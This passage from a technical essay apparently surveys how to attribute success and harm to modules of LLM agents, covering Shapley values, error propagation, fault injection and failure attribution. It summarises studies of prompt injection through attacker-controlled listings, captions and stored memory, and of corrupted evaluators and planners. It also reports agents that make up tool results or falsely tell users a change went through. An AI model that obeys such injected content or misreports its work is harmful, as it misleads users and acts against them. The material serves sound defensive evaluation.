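A broader comparison, *How good is your harness?* (2026), separated the effects of the model and the code around it (the harness) on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks. Choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others.

### Why shares of success are not shares of harm

The action module accounts for 39.8 of the 62.8 points gained on algebra, or 63%. Its share of the harm if the agent misbehaved could be different, because an agent can fail at a task without hurting anyone or complete it in a harmful way. For example, a checker that blocks every deletion lowers the email assistant's success rate whenever the user really wants a message deleted. If the score counts only completed tasks, the checker may get a negative share even though it prevents the most harmful act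 available to the assistant.

A module's share of the gain can depend greatly on how answers are scored. For one of the search agents in Chandradevan and colleagues' study, the answering role accounted for 38% of the gain when answers had to match exactly, but −5% under more lenient scoring. Training had mostly taught that role to format its answers correctly.

Lu and colleagues found a similar change in a team of agents that discusses medical cases. They replaced each agent's model in turn and measured the effect on diagnostic questions and on questions about medical ethics. Ranking the agents by these effects gave almost opposite orders for the two sets of questions. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score more than any other replacement. Part of the reversal may come from differences in the questions rather than in the scoring,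 and answering ethics questions well is not the same as treating patients safely. Even so, the accuracy ranking would have been a poor guide to which agent's model to replace to raise the ethics score.

Horovicz's similarity score can miss effects a tool has outside the response. If a tool looks up a share price correctly but also sends the user's request to a stranger, removing it and using another price tool might leave the response unchanged, so the first tool would appear unimportant.

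A Shapley value is as easy to calculate for harm as for success, but it needs careful interpretation. In the earlier example, the email assistant deletes a needed message only if its planner and its checker both fail. Either fault alone leaves the harm score at 1, but both together raise it to 10.

Each fault gets a Shapley value of 4.5, half of the increase, but repairing either module removes all of the added harm. The interaction is 9, which shows the danger more clearly than the equal shares do.

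A version of ShapleyFlow scored on harm would need different tasks and different replacements. The tasks would need to give the agent chances to do harm, such as hidden attacks or requests it has no permission to carry out. The score would need to cover what the agent did to files, money or messages, as well as what it wrote in its response. Running the tests in a sandbox would keep the harm from reaching anyone.

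The replacements should include modules that are faulty or under an attacker's control. Upgrading a planner from Llama3-8B to Claude measures only what a better planner adds, and a safety test also needs to measure what a worse one could do. The weight given to each combination of modules may need to change too, because the Shapley value treats every upgrade order as equally likely and faults do not occur in random combinations. If one message can mislead both the planner and the checker, the combination in which both fail should get more than its standard weight.

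Measuring rare harm would also require many more runs. If the agent did something harmful once in 1,000 attempts, running 250 tasks on each of 16 combinations would produce about four harmful acts. With so few events, the share of responsibility assigned to each of the four modules would mostly reflect chance. Attacks designed to cause the harm would produce more events, but the shares would describe those attacks, not ordinary use.

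People may disagree about how serious each kind of harm is. If the total score is a weighted sum, the experimenter can calculate separate Shapley values for deletions and unauthorised replies, then combine them under any weights without running the agent again. Worst-case influence can't be calculated this way, because the largest harm is not an average. But an experimenter who has tested every combination can find the most harmful one in the existing results and report it beside the Shapley values.

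## How far does a corrupted output travel through the agent?

When a module produces a wrong output, later modules may stop the error or pass it on. For example, if the email assistant's checker blocks only deletions, it stops a mistaken request to delete a message but lets a mistaken reply go out.

How far an error travels also depends on whether an attacker chose it. Attackers look for errors that later modules will accept, so tests with attacks come closer to measuring a module's worst-case influence than tests with accidental errors, which show what usually happens.

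### Attack success along each connection

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures attacks on 200 tasks set on shopping, classified-ad and discussion sites. In each task, a user gives the agent an ordinary request, while an attacker who controls one listing or post wants the agent to do something else, such as choose a particular item.

Their Agent Robustness Evaluation framework draws the agent as a directed graph and gives each arrow, or edge, a weight:

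λ(e) = E[ AdvIn(c) ]

Here c is the output that edge e carries during an attack. AdvIn(c), short for adversarial influence, is the highest attack success rate that c could lead to if the attacker corrupts nothing downstream. The E averages over the edge's outputs across runs. The weight is therefore an upper bound on attack success, whatever the later modules are, as long as the attacker does not corrupt them.

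Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a captioner, which describes images in words, and a policy model, which reads the descriptions and chooses actions. Suppose 80% of the captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows half of those instructions. The edge into the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that followed all of them would carry out the attacker's goal 80% of the time. The edge out of it has a weight of 0.4, because only 40% of the actions serve the attacker, and no later module can raise that figure unless the attacker corrupts it too.

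The fall in weight across a module shows how much of the attack the module stops. In one test, the weight fell from 0.92 to 0.31 across a policy model running on GPT-4o. The weight on each edge depends only on the modules before that edge, so a developer who replaces a later module can keep the earlier weights.

Wu and colleagues then added one of two checking modules to this agent. The evaluator reads a whole attempt and, if it rejects the attempt, writes advice for a second one. The value function scores several possible actions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attacker succeeded.

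| Agent | With an evaluator | With a value function |
|---|---|---|
| No checking module, policy model attacked | 31 | 31 |
| Sound checking module, policy model attacked | 25 | 26 |
| Both modules attacked | 36 | 38 |
| Only the checking module attacked | 8 | 8 |

An evaluator that was not attacked helped because it accepted only some of the harmful first attempts. The accepted first attempts accounted for 18 percentage points of attack success, and second attempts added another 7. An attacked evaluator accepted more of the harmful attempts, and some of its advice steered the policy model towards the attacker's goal. An attacked value function gave harmful actions higher scores.

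With the evaluator in place, the separate attacks succeeded in 25% and 8% of tasks, for a sum of 33%, while the combined attack succeeded in 36%. If the agent never pursues the attacker's goal without an attack, the interaction between the two attacks adds only 3 percentage points, compared with 4 for the value function. Most of the added risk therefore comes from giving the attacker a second way in, rather than from the two attacks reinforcing each other.

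These differences are small for 200 tasks. A success rate near 31% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the rise from 31% to 36% could be partly chance. The 8% is harder to dismiss, because the policy model's own input was clean in those runs. The rates also describe agents that have already been exposed to the attacker's content, because Wu and colleagues started each run on the page that contained the attacker's listing or post. They also chose tasks that an agent could solve without an attack.

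This kind of upper bound can also change when a defence adds a module. Wu and colleagues tried a consistency check in which the language model captions each image again and overrides any text that disagrees. The check reduced attack success almost to zero. However, earlier tests had given captions from the same language model a weight of 0.38 when the attacker targeted that model, so an attacker who knew about the check might succeed in up to 38% of tasks.

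### Planners and executors in later models

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, tested where corruption does most harm in agents made up of a planner and an executor. In agents built from small GPT-5 models, attacks that entered at the planner produced the intended harmful action in 82% of runs. Attacks that entered at the executor succeeded in 61% or 76% of runs, depending on the stage.

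Dong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted plan distorts every step that follows from it, whereas a corrupted step usually affects only that step. This difference did not appear in one set of tests with Gemini models, where the rate was 85% whichever module the attacker corrupted.

The planner also mattered more than the executor when nobody attacked the agent. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the agent completed only about 30% of tasks, even with the better Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor, it completed about 50%.

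The high attack rates probably overstate the danger from the same attacks today, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. The difference between planner and executor may last longer, because the planner gives instructions and the executor follows them.

### Injecting ordinary faults

Most wrong outputs come from ordinary errors rather than attacks, such as a database returning an old record or a model misreading a date. Engineers study such errors by fault injection, in which they put a known error into a module's output and record what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that they inject faults deliberately because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

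Fault injection was first used on processors and memory. Software engineers later applied it to the messages between online services, and some companies inject faults into systthat customers are using. Researchers now alter the messages, tool results and model responses inside AI agents. Injected errors are easy to repeat, but they don't adapt to what the agents do, as an attacker might. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how small errors spread between agents, doesn't cover such attackers.

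In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured the effect of using software to replace one detail of an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one. For example, an agent that asked for the weather in London would receive the weather in Manchester. Seven models each attempted the same tasks with and without this fault, using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools.

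Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the fault raised the share of wrong results from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the altered call ran and no call failed its format check, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats this larger rise as descriptive, because those pairs were selected by what happened in the faulty run. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city or date and repeat the call correctly.

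The fault raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate by only 0.6 points. There was usually no tool call to corrupt, because the model called no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with the fault, and it often made up the result. More than 94% of its results were wrong with or without the fault. A small effect can therefore mean either that an agent resists bad information or that it never used the information.

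The scoring method matters just as much. Gurram's main results, including the rise of 22 points, come from a program that checks the tool calls, their effects and the values in the answer. When a panel of three language models compared each answer with a reference text, the rise was 2.5 points. The panel marked most answers wrong even without the fault, partly because the reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers. Gurram also withdrew an earlier estimate of how often errors pass from one stage of a run to the next, after finding that the scoring could make the rate 100% by construction.

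### Current models and silent errors

Newer models lose less performance on average in some settings, but the losses vary widely. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 professional tasks and 25 tasks with common software applications. They altered one of four things the agent reads: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the context from earlier work or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removed information, added irrelevant information or made some of the information false.

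Average scores fell by 21.8% of their original value on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell by 5.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 46.6%, although DeepSeek had the higher score before the changes.

Which input was corrupted mattered more than how it was corrupted. Two changes to the same input were more likely to damage the same tasks than two changes of the same kind to different inputs. Corrupting the procedures did the most damage on the professional tasks, while corrupting the user's request did the most on the software tasks, so a developer can't assume that the most sensitive input in one setting will be the most sensitive in another.

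Errors that cause no visible failure seem to travel furthest. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. A call to a missing tool fails at once, but a tool with a false description still runs. Each group had only about 20 cases.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same pattern by recording an agent's tool responses, then replaying the run with one response changed. In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current. Each agent passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios, and all five did worst on data that was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty.

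The replay also lets a developer test a fix against the same fault. For the weakest agent, automatically retrying a failed call raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but no fix raised its pass rate on out-of-date data above about 4 in 10. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and injected only one fault at a time, so they present the pattern as a hypothesis.

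### Predicting the spread from each module's response

Testing every error at every entry point is expensive, and a developer has to start again whenever the connections between modules change. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how each module responds to errors, then calculate what happens when the modules work together. They call this method REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). Each module in their tests is a language model with its own role and instructions.

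Suppose an agent has a planner, a solver and a writer, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how much an error changes a module's input or output. The planner passes 0.8 of its input error to its output, the solver 0.5 and the writer 0.9. The solver takes in all of the planner's output error. The writer takes in 0.6 of the solver's output error and 0.3 of the planner's.

If an error of 0.5 enters at the planner, it spreads as follows.

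1. The planner's output has an error of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
2. The solver takes in all 0.4 and passes on half, so its output has an error of 0.2.
3. The writer takes in 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 from the solver and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 from the planner, a total of 0.24.
4. The final output has an error of 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216.

The same steps give the final error for the other entry points.

| Where an error of 0.5 enters | Planner's output | Solver's output | Writer's input | Final output |
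|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.216 |
| Solver | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| Writer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.450 |

An error at the writer causes the largest final error here because no later module can reduce it. An error at the planner ends up larger than one at the solver, even though it passes through more modules, because it reaches the writer by two routes. Even with a perfect solver, the planner's direct route to the writer would leave a final error of 0.108. Halving the share of error that the writer passes on, from 0.9 to 0.45, would halve the final error in all three cases.

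The modules' order of influence can differ from the one Dong and colleagues found, in which planners matter most. Their executor carries out the planner's instructions, so it is unlikely to reduce the effect of a bad one. In this example, by contrast, the solver removes half the error it receives. The order depends on numbers like this, so they have to be measured.

For a larger agent, Yu and colleagues write the same calculation with matrices:

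ŷ = C (I + W + W² + … + W<sup>L</sup>) M B z

B sets where the error z enters, and M applies each module's own response. Each W carries the errors along one more connection and through the module at its end. The identity matrix I leaves the errors where they are, C selects the final output, and L is the number of connections in the longest path. For an error at the planner, the direct route contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the route through the solver contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27. The final error is 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.27 + 0.27) = 0.216, as before.

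As in the earlier graphs, each run of a module counts as a separate copy, so the sum has a finite number of terms when the number of rounds is fixed.

### How REPA obtains the numbers

To estimate each module's response, Yu and colleagues ran the same question twice, once normally and once with an injected error. Another language model, the observer, compared the two runs and scored how much each module's input and output had changed, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source material and irrelevance. A factual error in a module's input may lead to invented content in its output, so each number in the example becomes a four-by-four table.

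REPA fits two of these tables for each module. One describes how errors from outside and from earlier modules combine in the module's input, and the other describes how the module turns input errors into output errors. Separating the two helps a developer choose a repair. If a writer module takes in too much of the planner's error, changing what it reads may help. If it passes on nearly all the error it takes in, it may need better instructions.

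Yu and colleagues fitted the tables on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on others. They measured the error only where it entered and calculated everything after that. The main tests used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They covered three Qwen models and six ways of connecting the modules, such as a simple chain, a debate and a vote.

### How accurate the predictions were

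Yu and colleagues compared REPA with direct regression, which fits one formula to predict the error in the final answer from the error at the entry point, without using anything in between. Rank correlation here measures how well the predicted order of the test conditions, from least to most affected, matches the measured order. Average error measures how far the predicted changes were from the measured ones.

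| Model | Rank correlation, direct regression | Rank correlation, REPA | Average error, direct regression | Average error, REPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

REPA's mean rank correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. Its average error of 0.22 was only slightly lower than direct regression's, and is large on a scale from 0 to 1. REPA is therefore much better at showing which arrangements are most vulnerable than at predicting the size of the change. Tests on ten subjects gave a similar result. For questions about photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39.

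The comparison probably overstates REPA's advantage somewhat. For each arrangement of modules, direct regression used one formula for all entry points, so it predicted the same final error wherever a given error entered. In the three-module example, it would predict one final error for cases that actually end at 0.216, 0.135 and 0.45. REPA, by contrast, used the entry point in its predictions. Fitting a separate direct formula for each entry point would show how much of the advantage comes from combining the modules' responses and how much from knowing where the error started.

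The scores are another weak point. The same kind of observer measured both the changes that REPA learned from and those it had to predict, so a consistent bias could make the predictions look better. The observer also received information about the injected error, though it was instructed not to treat this as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked their observer against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found good agreement on factual errors, but they note that this check used a different scoring procedure and does not validate the earlier measurements.

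Yu and colleagues measured accuracy separately from change in content, because a large change doesn't always make an answer wrong. Two different false statements may do equal damage, and some changes correct an earlier mistake. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the same factual error reached every module that read the shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it reached one module. Modules that received the correct facts could often compensate for one that didn't. Tests of single modules therefore understate the danger from an attacker who can corrupt a document that every module reads.

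### Repairing one module

Yu and colleagues also used the measurements to decide which module to repair. They disabled one or two modules in each arrangement, so that these output only a placeholder, and let each repair method restore one module's original instructions. REPA estimated how much of each module's decline came from the modules before it, then chose the module with the largest remaining decline. This method infers the cause from the symptoms and needs a healthy run of the same question for comparison.

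Accuracy rose from 0.17 with the faults to 0.31 after the repair, close to the healthy agent's 0.32. REPA did better than restoring a random module, the last module or the one whose output had changed most. However, a placeholder is much easier to notice than a plausible false statement. The repairs also relied on a separate formula that tracked only whether a module had done its job, so their success doesn't confirm REPA's predictions about factual errors.

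Another experiment used REPA to choose one module to receive extra evidence from a search. Compared with no search, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more text. Giving the evidence to every module used considerably more text. Accuracy was about 2 points higher than with REPA's choice for the 9-billion-parameter model, but 4 points lower for the largest model.

### The linear assumption

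REPA assumes that a module's response is linear, so an error twice as large in the input produces an error twice as large in the output. Many checkers don't respond linearly. One might stop a wildly wrong figure but approve one that is slightly off, so an attacker would choose the small error. If the writer passed on small errors in full and blocked large ones, a single number for its response would be wrong for both, even if it were right on average.

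REPA's tables also cannot contain negative numbers, so errors from two sources can only add up, although a module can reduce an error it receives. If the writer detected a mismatch between the planner's and the solver's outputs and went back to the source, two errors could do less harm than one, which REPA could not predict.

The method also cannot predict an error that starts inside a module. If the measured error at the entry point is zero, the predicted final error is zero, but a language model may make a mistake even when its input is correct. Yu and colleagues show that any error the local formulas leave out spreads through the same connections as the errors they account for. In the three-module example, an unexplained error of 0.1 in the planner's output would add 0.054 to the final error, while the same error in the writer's output would add the full 0.1.

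Their proof shows how such gaps accumulate, but not that they are small. The tests used only Qwen models and question-answering tasks. It is still unknown whether the method works for agents that use tools and choose their own next steps. For safety, REPA may be most useful for suggesting which connections to attack first in a worst-case test.

### What a fault-injection result proves

An agent that acts on an injected error may have had no sign that anything was wrong, for example if it has seen only one false report from a tool it has reason to trust. If it has also seen the truth, it had evidence of the error that it could have ignored.

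In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in 1,191 runs with injected faults. Five models handled customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. They used a fault only if they had shown that an agent could find evidence against the false information before using it. The agent decided whether to look for that evidence.

In one type of fault, the agent asks the airline's system to change a reservation, and the system reports success without changing anything. Rereading the reservation would reveal the problem. An agent adopts the error if it treats the change as complete, for example by telling the customer that the flight has changed. The main analysis covered 141 runs with this fault.

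| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the false report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Overall, 72% of the runs adopted the error, so the false report did spread, but this does not show that agents usually trust such a report over contrary evidence. Of the 44 runs that adopted the error and saw contrary evidence at some point, only 17 saw it before first use. Among all the runs that saw contrary evidence before first use, 30% adopted the error.

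Overall rates can also mislead when comparing models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the error in all 30 of its runs, but it never read the reservation again, so those runs don't test how it would respond to the truth. GPT-5.6-Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the error in one. The models differed in whether they checked, and a developer might remove much of that difference by making the executor read back every change automatically.

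The models chose whether to check, so the table alone cannot prove that timely evidence prevents errors. A paired experiment gives stronger evidence that it does. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to 0, and the number that adopted the error rose from 76 to all 115.

Some faults do support the stronger conclusion that the agents missed a contradiction in the information they had. In another type of fault, the tool returned a reservation with a false return date, and the same response showed an outbound flight that made the date impossible. The agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs.

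Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded with normal input and failed after a change. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. This shows that the corrupted information spread unnoticed, but the model can have ignored contrary evidence only in runs where such evidence appeared in time.

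Researchers need to know at which step an agent first relied on an error, but software is not yet good at finding it. In He and colleagues' tests, the most accurate automatic method identified the exact step in 51% of the runs in which the agent relied on an error. Several methods also flagged most of the runs in which a fault was present but the agent did not rely on it.

Agents often dropped the false claim later. In 27 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation only after using the false report, and in 26 of them it no longer claimed at the end that the change had gone through. In another 17, the agent saw the reservation beforehand and adopted the error anyway, and in 14 of those it still made the claim at the end. He et al. therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a claim and repairing the damage. Their tests did not measure repair. To measure it, a test of the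 email assistant would have to inspect the mailbox after each run, because a reply stays sent even if the assistant later admits it should not have sent it.

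## Can a harmful act be traced back to one module?

Failure attribution means tracing a recorded failure back to the module or step that caused it. The experimenter already knows where the error started in a fault-injection test, but after a real incident someone has to work it out from whatever the agent recorded.

Tracing a harmful act to one module is different from asking what a module could do. Suppose the email assistant deletes a message the user needed. The planner can cause a deletion whenever the checker approves it, but that doesn't show that the planner caused this one. The planner may have asked to archive the message, and a faulty executor may have deleted it instead. Conversely, proving that the planner caused this deletion would not show what else the planner could do.

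### Reading the log

The easiest method is to give a language model the log of a failed run and ask what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using Who&When, their benchmark of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts identified the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

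The experts relied on judgement and did not rerun the agents. The work took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways. Reading the whole log at once was best at finding the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time until a mistake appeared was best at finding the decisive step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%. The third method, which repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake, mostly scored between the other two.

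*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best later results. Its method traces which steps used information from earlier steps and shortlists up to four suspects. A language model then judges whether repairing each suspect would have prevented the failure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o did not know the right answer to the agents' task.

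| What the method had to find | Random guess | Best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, in a hand-built team | 12.0 | 53.4 | 74.1 |
| Step, in a hand-built team | 4.2 | 8.8 | 32.8 |
| Agent, in automatically generated teams | 29.1 | 51.1 | 66.7 |
| Step, in automatically generated teams | 19.1 | 16.6 | 50.0 |

Researchers have reported much higher scores on errors they injected. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small text classifier on labelled failures. It found the exact step in 90.9% of failures with an injected error, but in only 27.1% and 37.5% of failures in two sets of natural failures. The natural failures were harder partly because they had more steps to choose from (about 27 and 9 on average, compared with 6) and because the classifier had far fewer of them to learn from. However, the classifier still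 scored 86.8% on injected errors when Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the content words in each step. This suggests that injected errors leave recognisable traces in how a step is written, which real errors may not.

The position of the decisive step can also inflate scores. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. They also used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 customer-service failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. On the failures with a confirmed step, naming the last step did little better than chance. A deletion is more likely to have such a step than a failure to finish, so the confirmed cases are more relevant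 to safety.

*AgentAudit*, by Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), reads a log and assigns a failure to modules such as the planner, the memory or tool selection. It can report several causes at once. The test results are weak evidence because a single language model judged all the logs and was also one of the five models tested.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) raises the more basic objection that someone who only reads a finished log cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it.

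### Replaying the run

To test a suspected cause, an investigator can restore the agent to the moment before a step, change that step alone and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this method to compare 13 models as investigators. The failures came from agents that worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action, and the original agent then continued from that point five times. The score was

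causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The second term is needed because an agent may succeed on another attempt by luck. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

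A successful repair shows where someone could have prevented a failure, which may not be where the failure began. One 44-step run failed because of an email to a customer. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one with the original email. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none without the change. Across all the failures, pairs of models chose the same step to change only 62% of the time.

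The answer also depends on how responsibility is defined. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of the replacements tried for that step turns failure into success. Trying more replacements can therefore make more steps count as responsible for the same failure.

Replay also requires an accurate copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment and continued each with scripted actions. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools rarely failed and in 20 when they failed more often. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Restored copies always matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The differences never changed the final outcome in this test, but they might if a language model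 were choosing the actions.

Replay could in principle settle the dispute about the OpenClaw incident. An investigator would need a copy of Yue's inbox and of the agent's state just after compaction. If restoring the lost instruction stopped the deletions, that would support Yue's explanation. Another replay could remove any leftover instructions to be proactive, which the other user suspected were the cause.

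### Scoring what the agent had read

Both methods so far start from a failure, but an agent can also do something questionable without failing. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, explain any act by measuring how much each earlier item in the run raised its probability. An item is a message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or an earlier step of the agent's own. The method shows the model the history one item at a time and calculates

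gain of item i = log p(act | items 1 to i) − log p(act | items 1 to i − 1)

For example, if a memory raises the probability of a refund from 2% to 50%, its gain is log 25, or about 3.2. The method then tests individual sentences within the highest-scoring items, both by removing each sentence and by showing it alone.

In one case, a customer asked about a late parcel and the agent issued a refund. There was no technical fault, and the customer may well have been pleased, but the method traced the refund to a memory that earlier refunds had received high scores. In another, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair, mainly because the user had reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. Qian and colleagues constructed only eight runs, all with Llama-3.1-70B, so these cases illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

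*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents a much larger benchmark of 1,351 labelled runs. Of these, 532 led to an unsafe act, 410 to a refusal and 409 to an ordinary act that served the user's task. Each run has one item labelled as the primary cause. Some unsafe runs also have labels for the items that spread the attack or helped carry out the act.

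In one example, an instruction stored in memory later leads the agent to disclose banking records. The tool calls in between carry out the disclosure, but the memory is labeled as the primary cause. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, likewise warns that the step that executes a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. Even finding the right item may not identify the faulty module, because the memory module may have stored and returned the instruction exactly as designed. The fault could then lie with whichever module first accepted the instruction.

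Chen and colleagues tested two ways of scoring items. One adds them in order, as Qian and colleagues do, and the other removes each item in turn from the full history. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the highest-scoring item was the labelled cause.

| What the agent did | Adding items in order | Removing one item |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| Refusal | 15.4 | 69.7 |
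| Ordinary act | 62.1 | 37.2 |
| All runs | 36.9 | 53.7 |

Removal found the cause of an unsafe act in 85.2% of runs when the cause came immediately before the act, but in only 36.8% when it came earlier. This is a serious weakness for cases like the stored memory. Removal can also miss a cause that appears twice, just as removing one of two identical checkers changes nothing.

The labels are uncertain because language models did much of the labelling and some runs have other plausible explanations. Most of the runs are also fairly short, averaging 7 to 22 items depending on the source. By comparison, *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps.

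### When several modules share a decision

Who&When and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues each name one main cause per run, but a run may not have a single main cause. Suppose the email assistant's planner requested the deletion and its checker approved it. A different decision by either module would have saved the message. Who&When's rule would select the planner only because it acts first.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Something that contributed to an outcome has a degree of responsibility of

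1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it alone. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. If five of the others had switched sides, however, the vote would have been 6–5 and the remaining voter's choice would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When the vote really is 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1.

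Neither degree of responsibility nor Shapley values single out one module for the deletion. The planner and the checker could each have prevented it alone, like each majority voter in the 6–5 vote, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Shapley values split the harm equally between them, as in the earlier example. Shah's method, which uses Shapley values, gave two interacting steps 0.44 and 0.45 in a synthetic test.

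The result depends on the agent's design. Suppose two checkers both approve the deletion, but only one approval is needed. Each checker then has a degree of 1/2, because the other would also have had to refuse to prevent the deletion, while the planner still has a degree of 1. If the deletion needs both approvals, all three modules have a degree of 1.

The investigator also has to decide what else each module could have done. If the executor could have refused the command, it also has a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately because it depends on what someone knew at the time. A one-word request may have given the checker no way to determine that the user needed the message.

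People can still agree on a single step when they have a clear rule. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the earliest mistake responsible for each of 486 failures. Their agreement was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on longer programming tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is good evidence that such labels are consistent, but correcting a later step might also have prevented the failure.

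### What a collection of incidents can add

A single well-documented incident proves that a behaviour is possible, so the behaviour belongs on the map even if nobody predicted it. The incident may also reveal a connection that the developer left off the diagram, such as a shared log file.

A larger collection of logs can show which failures recur. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the MAST study, which identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 logs from teams of agents. The study found that poor coordination and flawed system design were as harmful as errors by individual models. Such patterns can be useful even when methods can't reliably trace single failures. For example, in the hand-built team from Who&When, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often.

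The counts also depend on how the collection was assembled. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a set of attacks on agents in which responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. Those responses also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so their large share of the successes does not show that outside services are the weakest point. After adjustment for other differences, the data did not show whether attacks through services were more likely to succeed than attacks through local files.

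An incident record cannot include harms that have not happened. If the email assistant handles 3,000 messages without deleting one that a user needed, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to similar messages, not to an attacker's. New tools and permissions can also make acts possible that were impossible before. If a developer installs a checker that approves everything, the planner can have a needed message deleted from that day on, but the incident record will stay empty until that happens.

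## If every module is safe, is the whole agent safe?

An agent can be unsafe even if each of its modules is safe on its own. In the email assistant, for example, changing the planner or the checker alone cannot cause a deletion, but changing both can. A developer may prefer to test each module before release because an incident record cannot rule out future harm, but passing those tests doesn't show that the whole agent is safe. Some good reasons to build agents from separate modules still hold despite this example.

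### The case for modular design

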